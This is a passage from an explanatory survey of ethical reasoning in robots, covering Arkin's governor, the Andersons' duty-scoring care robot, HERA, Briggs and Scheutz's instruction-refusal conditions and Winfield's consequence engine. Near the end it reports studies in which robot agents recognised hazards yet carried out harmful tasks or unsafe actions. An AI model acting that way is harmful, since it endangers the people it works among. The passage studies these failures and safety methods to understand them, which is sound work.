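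In another scenario, an enemy convoy stands near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. An order requires the aircraft to attack convoys, and no prohibition rules the attack out entirely. The governor rejects a position from which the bomb would damage the hospital and finds one that spares both buildings, but the people in the taxi may still die. The most difficult moral decision is how much harm the target justifies, and the program takes the answer from a table of made-up values. The table allows this much harm for a target of this importance, so the program classes the attack as ethical.

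These runs tested whether the program draws the right conclusion from the evidence it receives, not whether a robot can recognise a funeral or tell a fighter from a mourner. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will eventually identify targets accurately, though they admit that this is beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expect robots to surpass people because of faster processing, more kinds of sensor and data shared over a network. Those advantages would help a robot find a vehicle, but it is less clear that they would help it identify a soldier in a crowd. The runs also did not compare the program with human soldiers, although Arkin's broader hypothesis is that robots could fight more humanely than people do.

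The governor handles doubt about the target cautiously, but it cannot correct for facts missing from its evidence. If the robot is unsure who the target is, it holds fire. But if the map leaves out a cemetery, the evidence generator has no basis for reporting that a landmark is near, so the prohibition evaluates to false and the governor permits the attack.

A second module, the ethical adaptor, deals with attacks that turn out worse than the robot predicted. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with its forecast, and the adaptor raises a variable that the team calls guilt (they stress that the robot does not feel any). In their worked example, a bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building when the forecast expected neither:

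$$0.75 \times (2 \times 1 + 1 \times 50 + 1 \times 25) = 57.75$$

Each of the two deaths has a weight of 1. Exceeding the permitted number of deaths adds 50, the excess damage to buildings adds 25, and the factor 0.75 reflects the importance of the mission. As the total rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At 100 it loses them all until a review after the mission, though it can still do reconnaissance.

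The team acknowledges that it chose the weights arbitrarily. Even so, in the example, an unexpected excess counts far more than the deaths themselves. The two deaths would have added only 1.5 if the forecast had included them and the table had allowed them. The adaptor also acts only after the harm has happened.

Arkin told Robohub about another version for health care, an "intervening" governor that prompts the robot to step in. A veto works well when doing nothing is safe, which is often not the case in a care home.

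### Scoring duties and learning from cases

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, argue that ethical behaviour includes bringing about good results as well as avoiding wrong acts. They want the robot to use its ethical principle to pick the best action available, not just to veto wrong ones.

The Andersons start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which are binding unless another duty overrides them in the case at hand. Ross's list includes keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. Defenders of the theory offer no general rule for conflicts between duties, but they say that people can see which duty should take priority in a particular case. The Andersons collect such judgements and have a program work out a rule that fits them.

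Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Suppose a resident of a care home refuses a medicine and will suffer harm without it. If the robot notifies a nurse, it scores +1 for preventing harm and -1 for respecting the resident's autonomy. If it notifies no one, it scores -1 and +1. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, -2). The experts judge that notifying is right, so the program stores (2, -2) as a positive example and the reverse, (-2, 2), as a negative one.

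The program then uses inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning, to search for a logical rule that covers every positive example and no negative ones. In the Andersons' early work on medical decisions, there were only 18 possible cases. The program learned a rule from four of them that matched the experts' judgements on the other 14. Under this rule, health workers should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision was not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to either any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

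The Andersons believed that nobody had stated this principle before, and they took it as a sign that machines could help advance ethics. However, there were only 18 cases, few enough for a philosopher to judge in an afternoon. The result shows that the method works on a small problem with three duties, but not that it would cope with the many considerations in ordinary care.

### When the robot reminds, waits or notifies

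The Andersons put the method into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in about 2010. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015), they say they believe it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to decide its actions. Its choices were narrow. They wrote in Scientific American that it could decide whether and when to keep reminding a patient about a medicine, or accept the patient's refusal.

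The Andersons later had their software learn a principle for medication reminders. Let $\Delta_H$, $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_A$ be the differences between two actions in preventing harm, providing benefit and respecting autonomy. Action $a_1$ is preferable to $a_2$ if at least one line of this rule holds:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(a_1, a_2) = \;& (\Delta_H \ge 1) \\
\lor\;& (\Delta_B \ge 3) \\
\lor\;& (\Delta_H \ge -1 \,\land\, \Delta_B \ge -3 \,\land\, \Delta_A \ge -1)
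\end{aligned}
$$

Scores for harm and autonomy run from -1 to +1, and scores for benefit from -2 to +2. The table shows how the rule applies to three refusals, with scores listed in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. The harm and autonomy scores in the last row come from the Andersons, and the other scores are illustrative.

| What the resident loses without the dose | Notify | Do not notify | Difference | Robot's choice |
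|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little comfort | (0, 1, -1) | (0, -1, 1) | (0, 2, -2) | Accept the refusal |
| A large benefit | (0, 2, -1) | (0, -2, 1) | (0, 4, -2) | Notify |
| Protection from harm | (1, 0, -1) | (-1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, -2) | Notify |

When notifying would add only a little comfort, the difference of (0, 2, -2) satisfies no part of the rule, so notifying is not preferable. Reversing the comparison gives (0, -2, 2), which satisfies the rule's autonomy condition, so the robot leaves the resident alone. In effect, preventing harm outweighs autonomy, but providing a benefit outweighs it only if the benefit is large.

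The scores also change over time. Before the robot starts, a doctor or other overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how many hours that harm would take to occur. They also enter similar figures for lost benefit. The robot uses these figures to raise the scores for reminding and lower the scores for staying silent. Once the resident disregards a reminder, the robot also starts raising the scores for notifying and lowering those for not notifying.

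Suppose a dose is due at noon, and missing it causes no loss of benefit but one degree of harm after four hours. Assume the harm score grows at a constant rate and can take fractional values. After $t$ hours, reminding scores $t/4$ on harm and staying silent scores $-t/4$, so $\Delta_H = t/2$. The difference in autonomy stays at $-2$.

| Time | Actions compared | $\Delta_H$ | What the robot does |
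|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pm | Remind or stay silent | 0.5 | Waits |
| Just after 2 pm | Remind or stay silent | Just over 1 | Reminds, and the resident says "later" |
| 3 pm | Notify or accept the delay | 0.5 | Waits |
| Just after 4 pm | Notify or accept the delay | Just over 1 | Notifies the nurse |

Starting the second count from zero gives the resident time to respond. If the harm score carried over from the reminder, the robot would call the nurse at the first refusal. But on these figures, the robot calls the nurse only when the harm has already reached its full level. To make it call earlier, the doctor would have to enter a shorter time than the true one. The learned rule sets how much harm justifies calling the nurse, but the timing depends on the doctor's estimates and on how the programmer makes the scores grow.

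The Andersons argue that a robot like this minimally satisfies Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent, because it calculates the best action from a principle. That fairly describes how the robot chooses an action, but a doctor types in the information that missing a dose is harmful.

### GenEth and the driving cases

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) turned the method into a general tool. GenEth starts with no duties. An ethicist describes a dilemma, enters cases and says which action is right in each, and the program gradually builds a list of duties. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist then has to name a duty that separates them or use a wider range of scores.

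GenEth's main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave the driver alone. The differences in favour of leaving the driver alone are 0 for collision, 0 for lane and 2 for autonomy. GenEth begins with the most permissive rule, which sets the minimum for every difference at -2 and so accepts both this case and its reverse, (0, 0, -2). It then raises the minimums until the rule rejects the reverse. Raising the minimum for autonomy to -1 is enough.

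In the next case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane and the car should take over, so the differences are (0, 2, -2). The current rule rejects this because the autonomy difference is below -1. Tightening the rule cannot make it accept a new case, so GenEth adds an alternative that accepts any action with a lane difference of at least 1. It also tightens the original alternative so that the action may be at most 1 worse on staying in lane. Together, the two alternatives accept both correct choices and reject their reverses.

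After six cases, GenEth had a rule with five alternatives. One action is preferable to another if any of these is true:

- It is better at keeping the car in its lane.
- It is better at preventing a collision.
- It is better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It is better at keeping to the speed limit and at most 1 worse at preventing harm.
- It is at most 1 worse on lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

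The program can explain a decision by showing the user which part of the rule decided the case and which example that part came from. The Andersons chose logical rules over statistical methods partly for this reason. They also report an earlier proof that adding up the duties with fixed weights cannot capture the relationships they found between them.

The rule can still go wrong outside its six cases. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the automatic control would steer back. Under the rule, taking control is preferable because it is better for staying in lane, but leaving the driver alone is also preferable because it is better for preventing harm. The Andersons' scheme treats this as a tie, so the car could take either action. Adding this case would fix the problem, and the Andersons expect further cases to refine the rule, but someone has to think of the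 case before the car encounters it.

Five ethicists later agreed with most of GenEth's answers. The Andersons think such agreement will be common in the areas where robots work, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. They also say that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

### The later eldercare robot and its critics

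The later work gave the Nao more actions to choose from. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot that keeps a table of six actions, each scored on seven duties. The actions include charging its battery, reminding a patient and notifying an overseer. The robot updates the scores from what it perceives, sorts the actions with its learned principle and carries out the top one. In their example, the robot reminds the patient. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, report versions in simulation and on a real robot.

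The Andersons' robot uses ethics to choose all its actions. Even recharging is weighed against the other actions, because a robot with a flat battery can't help anyone. Headleand's threshold agents struck a similar balance by switching behaviour at a fixed level of welfare. The Andersons' robot instead compares every action on every duty, so a designer can see why it chose to recharge.

One reply, *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have a single duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means choosing an action whose expected result is good enough. This theory gives the same answer as the Andersons' in their own example of overriding an elderly patient's wishes, so the example can't show that several duties are better than one. The Andersons would answer that theories with one absolute duty have known exceptions, but they would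 need a case in which the two methods disagree and the experts side with theirs.

The philosopher Misselhorn proposes that a care robot should act as its user's "moral avatar", following that person's values. One resident may prefer pain to being nagged, while another may want the nurse called at once. A robot using a principle learned from ethicists would treat both residents alike unless a score reflected the difference. But a moral avatar would have less reason to overrule a user whose values lead to serious harm.

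### Causal graphs in HERA

Arkin's prohibitions and the Andersons' scores each commit the robot to one way of judging actions. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), which Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel presented in 2017, separates the description of a situation from the ethical principle used to judge it. A designer writes a causal graph linking actions to their consequences, assigns each consequence a value and records what the agent intends. HERA can then test the same action against several principles.

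The standard example is a runaway trolley heading for five people. In one version, an agent can turn it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, the agent can stop it by pushing a man into its path. If each survivor counts +1 and each death -1, acting gives $5 - 1 = 4$ in both versions and doing nothing gives $1 - 5 = -4$, so a utilitarian test permits both turning the trolley and pushing the man.

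HERA can also apply the doctrine of double effect, which allows a harmful side effect under certain conditions but forbids using harm as a means to a good result. To tell the two apart, the program removes the harm from the graph and checks whether the good result still follows. Turning the trolley would save the five even if nobody were standing on the side track, so the death there is a side effect. Pushing the man saves the five only if the trolley hits him, so the harm is the means of saving them and the doctrine forbids the push.

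HERA shows clearly where ethical theories disagree but does not settle which one a robot should follow. It also needs a complete causal graph for each situation. A person can write one for a trolley problem, but a robot in a kitchen would have to build its own from what it sees. If the graph left out a consequence, none of the principles would take it into account.

### Refusing an instruction

A robot may also receive an order it ought not to follow. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, then at Tufts University, set out conditions in 2015 that an instruction should meet before a robot accepts it. The robot asks five questions:

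1. Do I know how to do this?
2. Am I physically able to do it?
3. Can I do it now, given my other goals?
4. Does my role oblige me to do it for this person?
5. Would it break any rule or norm?

If a question gets a bad answer, the robot refuses and explains why, so the person can correct a mistake or offer new information. Only the last two questions are clearly ethical. The others matter because a refusal for lack of ability calls for a different reply from a refusal on principle.

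In one demonstration, a Nao robot stands on a table and a person tells it to walk forward. It refuses because there is no support ahead. When the person promises to catch it, the robot walks off the edge into their hands. In another demonstration, a person tells the robot to turn off its obstacle detection, and it refuses because that person lacks the authority.

These demonstrations show the conversation working in prepared situations. But the robot at the edge took the person's word, which would have led to a fall if the person had been lying. A useful robot has to accept some information from people, so it needs a way to judge who is reliable and what the risk is if they are wrong.

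Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* considers robots for people with mild cognitive impairment, who may need help with reminders and household chores. It proposes guiding the robots with deontic logic, a formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. It is hard to decide in advance whose orders such a robot should follow, because the same person may be able to make some decisions but not others.

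### One refusal under four designs

One case shows what the makers of each design must do. A resident refuses a dose of medication, though missing it will cause harm, and tells the robot not to inform the nurse.

A governor needs rules, including any exceptions, that cover a conflict before it arises. If its makers prohibited it from revealing private information and obliged it to report missed doses, the prohibition would take precedence however great the harm. They could write an exception for serious harm, as people do in SLEEC rules, which set out a robot's social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements along with their exceptions.

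The Andersons' robot would notify the nurse, because preventing harm outweighs autonomy in its learned rule. Its makers can avoid writing out every rule, but they need experts who agree on cases and a reliable way to score actions. If none of the cases involved privacy, the robot would have no duty of privacy to score and would count the request for secrecy only as part of autonomy.

HERA's makers would have to add the causal link from silence to harm, assign values to the harm and to the loss of privacy, and choose a principle. A robot with Briggs and Scheutz's conditions would check whether a resident has the authority to order it to stay silent and whether silence breaks a norm, and it might well refuse. If it did, it would still need something like the Andersons' ranking to decide between calling the nurse and trying another reminder.

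Suppose the resident took the pill while the robot was looking the other way. All four designs would reason correctly from the false belief that the dose was missed. Arkin requires a minimum level of certainty before the robot acts, and otherwise has it do nothing. That suits a weapon, because failing to shoot an enemy is usually less serious than killing a civilian. In the care home, it would keep an unsure robot silent even when the resident really had missed the dose. The Andersons leave probability to whichever part of the system computes the scores, so their rule receives each score with no measure of its uncertainty. A sensible addition for a care robot would be to ask the resident, or check the pill box, before either action.

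Robots now in people's homes face similar choices. ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a companion robot for older people who live alone. Berlinger et al. (2026) describe it as built on large language models. It keeps track of medication and can notify a caregiver. It also has fixed limits on what it will do, which resemble a governor's prohibitions more than the Andersons' duty scores.

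## Simulating each action before taking it

Arkin's governor, the Andersons' care robot and HERA depend on people to specify the consequences of an action. Someone enters the number of hours before a missed dose does harm, or draws the causal link between a trolley and the five people on the track. The robot at the hole, which Winfield and colleagues presented in 2014, predicts some consequences itself. Twice a second, it simulates the actions it could take next and checks who would end up in the hole.

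Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, recalls that until 2014 he thought nobody could build a robot that chose its actions by ethical rules. He changed his mind when he considered a person about to walk into a hole in the pavement. An onlooker who steps in needs good will, but must also be able to predict where the person is heading. Robot simulators could already make such predictions.

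### The consequence engine

The consequence engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, and the robot can still drive and avoid obstacles without it. Winfield and colleagues call the rescuing robot A, after Asimov, and the proxy human H. Each cycle of the engine has five steps:

1. The tracking system reports where the robots are and which way they are heading, and the engine sets up its simulated arena to match.
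2. The engine simulates A carrying out one candidate action while H keeps moving. The simulated A runs the same control program as the real one. The engine then resets the arena and does the same for the next candidate.
3. An evaluator gives each simulated result one number for the danger to A and another for the danger to H.
4. A separate layer of logic applies a safety rule and an ethical rule to these numbers.
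5. When it has tested every candidate, the engine passes the actions to the controller's action selection with a weight for each. Half a second after the cycle began, the next one starts from fresh positions.

Because prediction and judgement are separate steps, the same simulation can serve different purposes. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield explains that a "bad" result could mean an unsafe one, an unethical one or one that breaks an industry standard. "Popperian creatures" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for creatures that can try out actions internally and discard the bad ones. A creature without this ability has to learn from real attempts, so it can't learn if its first mistake is fatal.

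Winfield describes the engine as a governor, which fits a robot that is protecting itself. The description fits the rescue less well, because the engine also ranks actions, and if only one action would save H, ruling out the others amounts to ordering that one. In this respect the engine is more like the Andersons' duty scores than Arkin's veto.

### Four actions and one rule

Winfield and colleagues explain the ethical rule with a simplified case in which a robot and a human are both approaching a hole and the robot has four possible actions. They rate outcomes from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with a low-speed collision rated 4.

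| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |

Let $r(a)$ be the danger to the robot if it takes action $a$, and $h(a)$ the danger to the human. The published rule is then

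$$
\text{output} =
\begin{cases}
\text{the actions that are safe for the robot} & \text{if } h(a) \text{ is the same for every } a \\
\text{the actions with the lowest } h(a) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

In the table, the human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They differ, so the second line applies and the robot goes ahead right, into the human's path. A robot with only the safety rule would have gone left or stood still. If the human were going to fall whatever the robot did, all four scores would be 10 and the robot would protect itself.

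The second line ignores the robot's own danger, so it can allow the robot to endanger itself needlessly. Suppose the human is walking safely past the hole and would be harmed only if the robot turned right and bumped into her. Her scores are then 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because they still differ, the rule outputs the three actions that score 0 for her, including driving straight into the hole. Under strict priority, the robot would then compare those three by its own safety and reject that one. The working robot avoided the problem because its engine separately penalised actions that took A into the hole.

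The table also does not show whether the human comes first or merely counts equally. Adding the two columns gives totals of 10, 20, 8 and 10, so a robot that minimised total danger would also choose ahead right, and in 2025 Winfield described that action as having the lowest combined value. The two methods would choose different actions if blocking the human would destroy the robot. Ahead right would then score 10 and 4, a total of 14, and a robot that minimised the total would let the human fall. Under the published rule, the robot would still move to block the human.

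### What half a second buys

The robot can consider only as many actions as it can simulate before the next cycle. A's internal simulation used Stage, which ran about 600 times faster than real time on the laptop. In half a second it could therefore simulate

$$600 \times 0.5\ \text{s} = 300\ \text{s}$$

of movement. Winfield and colleagues chose to look 10 seconds ahead, which leaves room for $300 / 10 = 30$ actions. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have cut the number to 15.

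The paper equates 10 seconds with 0.7 metres of travel for H and at most 1 metre for A, which makes A's top speed 0.1 metres per second. Elsewhere it gives a maximum of 1.0 metre per second, but at that speed A would cross the 2.2-metre arena in just over two seconds, so the lower figure must be right. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) also puts an e-puck's top speed at about 0.1 metres per second. The larger number is probably a setting in the drive command, with 1.0 meaning full speed.

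Stage could simulate 300 seconds of movement in each of A's half-second cycles because it models simple wheeled robots on a flat floor. *Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) mentions a humanoid with a complicated body whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation. In half a second, that robot could simulate only one action, an eighth of a second ahead. Simulating 300 seconds of movement would have taken it 20 minutes. Winfield thought the main difficulty was finding the right level of detail, since a detailed simulation is slow and a crude one predicts the wrong things. He suggested that a robot might vary the detail according to the danger.

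### From the table to a map of the arena

Winfield and colleagues laid a six-by-five grid of points over a one-metre square around the hole and the goal. Each of the thirty actions was to drive to one of these points, some of which lay inside the hole. Thirty actions are too many to score by hand, and the right scores change as the robots move.

Potential functions score the points by assigning a number to every place in the arena, like heights on a map, and the robot heads for low values. One function slopes down to A's goal, with its value proportional to the distance from the goal. A second, stronger function slopes down towards H, but it is zero unless the simulation shows that H is in danger. The engine adds the two at each grid point, and the logic layer then takes account of the danger predicted for each robot.

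Suppose both functions are proportional to distance, with invented weights of 1 for the goal and 3 for the rescue. Point P is 0.2 metres from the goal and 0.8 metres from H. Point Q is 0.7 metres from the goal and 0.2 metres from H. While H is safe, P scores 0.2 and Q scores 0.7, so A drives to P, which has the lower score. When the simulation predicts a fall, P's score rises to $0.2 + 3(0.8) = 2.6$ and Q's to $0.7 + 3(0.2) = 1.3$, so A turns towards Q.

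In the real arena, the second function built in the designers' decision that A should approach a robot in danger, so A used the simulation mainly to determine when to do so. In the four-action example, the robot instead finds out by simulation that moving into the human's path would help. Winfield and colleagues say the second function was not strictly necessary, though it made A react much faster. They report no runs without it, so the experiment can't show how well A would have found the rescue from the simulated outcomes alone.

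### One proxy human, then two

In the first trial, A was alone and the direct route to its goal led into the hole. A went around the hole every time. This trial was the baseline for the other two.

The second trial added H, and A rescued it in every run, although the paper doesn't give the number of runs. In a typical run, A's engine predicted H's fall about 4 seconds in. A reached H at around 5.6 seconds and its own goal at about 15 seconds.

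Winfield wrote in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) that the team wanted to report something more than a robot that worked. So they added a second proxy human, H2. H and H2 started at equal distances from the hole, both heading for it, and A ran exactly the same program. The results over 33 runs were:

| Proxy humans rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 42% |
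| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

A saved at least one robot in 19 of 33 runs, or about 58%. It saved neither in the other 14, which is surprising because, as Winfield notes, it clearly had time to reach one. The videos showed A starting towards one robot, turning towards the other, and losing so much time that both fell. Winfield called this dithering, and *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes the robot as "pathologically indecisive".

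This happens because the engine keeps no record of its last decision and scores all the actions again every half second from the current positions. When H and H2 are in equal danger, the scores don't favour either one. If both attract A in proportion to distance, as in the example with P and Q, every point on the line between them has the same rescue score, because moving 10 centimetres closer to one takes A 10 centimetres further from the other. A tiny change in the tracking data can then reverse the choice.

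Noise helped by making the situation less symmetrical. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, and the engine checked for danger only twice a second, so in some runs it detected the danger to one robot one cycle before the danger to the other. A then headed for that robot, and the run became much like the second trial. In the three double rescues, A happened to finish the first rescue quickly enough to reach the other robot. With perfectly matched robots, A would probably have failed more often.

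Winfield and colleagues deliberately gave A no rule for choosing between H and H2 because they considered such a rule a matter for ethics rather than engineering. That is a fair reason not to decide whose life matters more, but A could have picked one at random and stuck to its choice. This would have favoured neither and would probably have saved at least one robot in most runs. A failed because its program had no memory of its own decisions, so the failures are little evidence of how hard the moral question is.

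### What the laboratory supplied

A depended on equipment that no robot in a street would have. The tracking system followed reflective markers on each robot, so A had precise positions without recognising anything. The simulator ran on a laptop, although Winfield argues that it is logically inside the robot, which is true of the design. A robot that had to find people with its own camera would also need computing power for vision, and Blum and colleagues expect vision to compete with the simulation for the same processor.

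A's model of the arena was fixed, so if someone had moved the hole during a run, A would have gone on protecting H from the hole's old position. A also modelled H simply, assuming that it would keep going in a straight line at its current speed. H never drove perfectly straight, but this caused little trouble. Each cycle started from H's real position, so the prediction improved as A got closer.

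A more serious fault of the straight-line model is that it treats all people as unaware of the danger. A pedestrian who has seen the hole and means to step around it at the last moment looks the same to A as one staring at a phone. In some later experiments, Winfield's robot could call out "danger!" and stay back if the proxy human replied that it had understood. A person who can hear and answer could avoid an unwanted rescue this way.

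The rescue also relied on H's own reflexes. The table counts the encounter as a collision, but H swerved before the robots touched. The humanoid version that Vanderelst and Winfield built later also relied on H's reflexes.

### When the prediction is wrong

Winfield argued in 2014 that an internal model could not make a robot less safe. He reasoned that if the model labels a safe action unsafe, the robot is merely more cautious than it needs to be. If the model labels an unsafe action safe, the robot may do something dangerous, but it would have done the same without the model.

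The argument holds for each mistake alone but fails when both happen together. Suppose the controller would have chosen to brake, which is safe, but the engine wrongly rules out braking and wrongly approves a left turn. The robot then turns left into danger, which it would not have done without the engine.

It also fails once the robot has a duty to rescue. A false alarm in a governor holds the robot back, whereas one in the consequence engine sends it to intercept someone. If robot A wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will fall, it drives into the path of someone who was safe and raises that person's danger from 0 to 4 on the published scale. Extending the engine to protect a nearby human may be as easy to program as Winfield expected, but a mistake can then endanger that person.

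He was hopeful about checking the engine's logic because the same inputs always lead to the same outputs. He and other colleagues later applied model checking to a version of the engine.

### The corridor experiment

Blum and colleagues gave the engine a harder prediction problem that involved no rescue. One e-puck, the smart robot, had to travel two metres along a one-metre-wide corridor while five others wandered around, bouncing off the walls and each other. These five represented pedestrians looking at their phones. The engine had to predict how they would react to the walls and each other as well as to the smart robot.

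An action counted as dangerous if the simulation showed another robot coming within 22 centimetres at any point. The engine gave each action a base value for progress along the corridor and subtracted a very large penalty if the action was dangerous. Because the penalty was the same for all dangerous actions, a robot with only dangerous options took the one that made the most progress. The graded scale from 0 to 10 in the earlier table would let a robot choose the least dangerous option instead.

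To save computing time, the engine ignored robots and destinations outside an area of attention around the smart robot. It also varied how far ahead it simulated each action, from 7.5 to 15 seconds. After a safe result, it simulated that action 50% further ahead in the next cycle, and after a dangerous one it cut the time by 20% and ran the simulation again. In a crowded corridor, almost any action eventually leads to a close encounter, so a robot that simulated far enough ahead would rate every action as dangerous and might never move.

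The comparison robot drove straight for the far end and used its infrared sensors to avoid anything that came within a few centimetres. Each controller ran 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation, with matching starting positions. The "danger ratio" is the share of a run during which another robot was within 22 centimetres.

| Average per run | Reactive, real | Engine, real | Reactive, simulated | Engine, simulated |
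|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger ratio | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

With real robots, the engine cut the danger ratio by more than nine-tenths, but the robot travelled 37% further and took 61% longer. Winfield's summary in Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018) gives the final danger ratio as zero, which is nearly true of the simulated runs (0.3%) but not of the real ones (2.0%). The simulated runs used the same software for the test world and the internal model, so the predictions were almost perfect. The difference roughly indicates how much danger real conditions add, even with precise tracking and identical robots whose program the engine already had.

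The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from prediction. The smart robot had the tracked positions of the others, while the reactive one could sense only objects within a few centimetres and had no instruction to keep 22 centimetres away. A better comparison would have used a reactive robot that had the same tracking data and steered away from anything closer than 22 centimetres. The danger ratio also measures intrusions into personal space rather than collisions, which the reactive robot's sensors were meant to prevent.

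Only one robot in the corridor had a consequence engine. In a separate test, Winfield sent two robots with consequence engines towards each other, each predicting that the other would go straight on. They passed smoothly in four runs out of five. In the fifth, each robot's prediction was reasonable but wrong, because both turned the same way at the same moment. They blocked each other, as people sometimes do on a pavement, before getting past.

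### Simulators and learned world models since 2025

In 2025 Winfield wrote that there were still no ethical robots in the real world, but robots that predict what people will do have left the laboratory. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that crossed a busy science museum during a holiday, using its own camera and computer. In 20 trials it often had to get past about ten people, and the researchers saw no collisions. It took about 0.15 seconds to plan each movement. It worked without the overhead tracking and the laptop that A relied on, but it could not see people beside or behind it. A human supervisor went with it, and it protected people only from collisions with itself.

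Researchers also still use the straight-line model, mostly as a baseline. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) compared a learned model of pedestrians with one that assumed constant velocity, using ten test runs for each.

Another improvement is to simulate each action several times under different assumptions. Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction*, did this for a robot arm that has to put an object down where it won't slide or topple. The robot can't see an object's friction or centre of mass, so the program draws $M$ plausible sets of values $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(M)}$, simulates the placement with each, and averages the results:

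$$\hat{U}(a) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Phi(a, \theta^{(m)})$$

Here $\Phi$ measures how much extra motion the placement causes. A final check of seven positions, with three draws each, ran 21 simulations with full rigid-body physics in 0.55 seconds. One cycle of Winfield's engine takes about as long.

Hu and colleagues tested the stability of objects rather than harm to people, but the robot at the hole could use the same averaging. Let $p$ be the probability that the pedestrian hasn't noticed the hole. If the robot stands still, her expected danger on Winfield's scale is $10p$. If it blocks her, her danger is 4, assuming blocking always works. The robot should then step in only if $p$ is more than 0.4. The 2014 robot acted as if $p$ were 1.

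Other groups have replaced the hand-written simulator with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, often as video. They use it to check vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), the robot's model proposes half a second of movement and a filter simulates it. If the filter predicts no violation of the safety constraints, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter simulates 15 alternatives and picks the one with the fewest violations. This method is very similar to the consequence engine but looks ahead for a much shorter time. In two sets of simulated tasks, the filter overrode the first proposal in 3.6% and 4.9% of decisions. For those runs, it used the test simulator as its world model, which gave it the same advantage as the simulated robots in the corridor.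 The researchers also tested learned models instead of the simulator.

*WAtcher* (2026) takes the prediction from inside the robot's control network, which already generates future images to choose its movements. It checks the prediction for hazardous contact and for objects that lose their support.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a learned model's inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, and that a program searching for the best action will tend to favour those about which the model is too optimistic. If 30 actions are equally dangerous and the model makes a random error about each, the robot will pick the one whose danger the model underestimates the most. Testing more candidates makes this worse. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (January 2026) reported that researchers had done little work on using video models for safety, and that such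 models are least reliable in rare situations that their training data did not cover, such as many accidents.

A robot can also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested robot agents based on vision-language models in 91 simulated household scenes with a hazard. Most of the agents recognised the risk when asked about it, but few refused the task when they had to act. In about half of the episodes that ended in harm, the robot models never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The consequence engine can't overlook the danger to H in this way, because it scores that danger in every cycle.

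*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested thirteen robot control models, some with world models, on instructions that could injure someone directly or through fire, electricity, water or a fall. Ten model families produced an unsafe action every time under the strictest criterion, which counts any movement above a small threshold as unsafe. The researchers judged the proposed movements without carrying them out. Under this criterion, the safe response is to refuse or keep still, although standing still scores 10 for the human in Winfield's table.

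*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) reports one of the few recent tests of robots that are supposed to step in. Its robot watches people and approaches when, for example, someone slumps onto a sofa. In 20 cases that called for a warning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mistimed the warning by an average of 4.1 seconds. By comparison, A had less than two seconds at the hole between predicting that H would fall and reaching it.

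## Scoring outcomes by Asimov's laws, and reversing the score

Nobody gave the e-puck at the hole an order, so it could not show whether a robot would put a person's safety above obedience. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a robot that had to deal with all three of Asimov's laws. The robot was a Nao, a small humanoid that the Andersons had also programmed. In a 2015 blog post, *Towards ethical robots*, Winfield wrote that e-pucks were not ideal for research that is essentially about how robots and people interact. The two machines had so little in common that Vanderelst rewrote the whole system from scratch.

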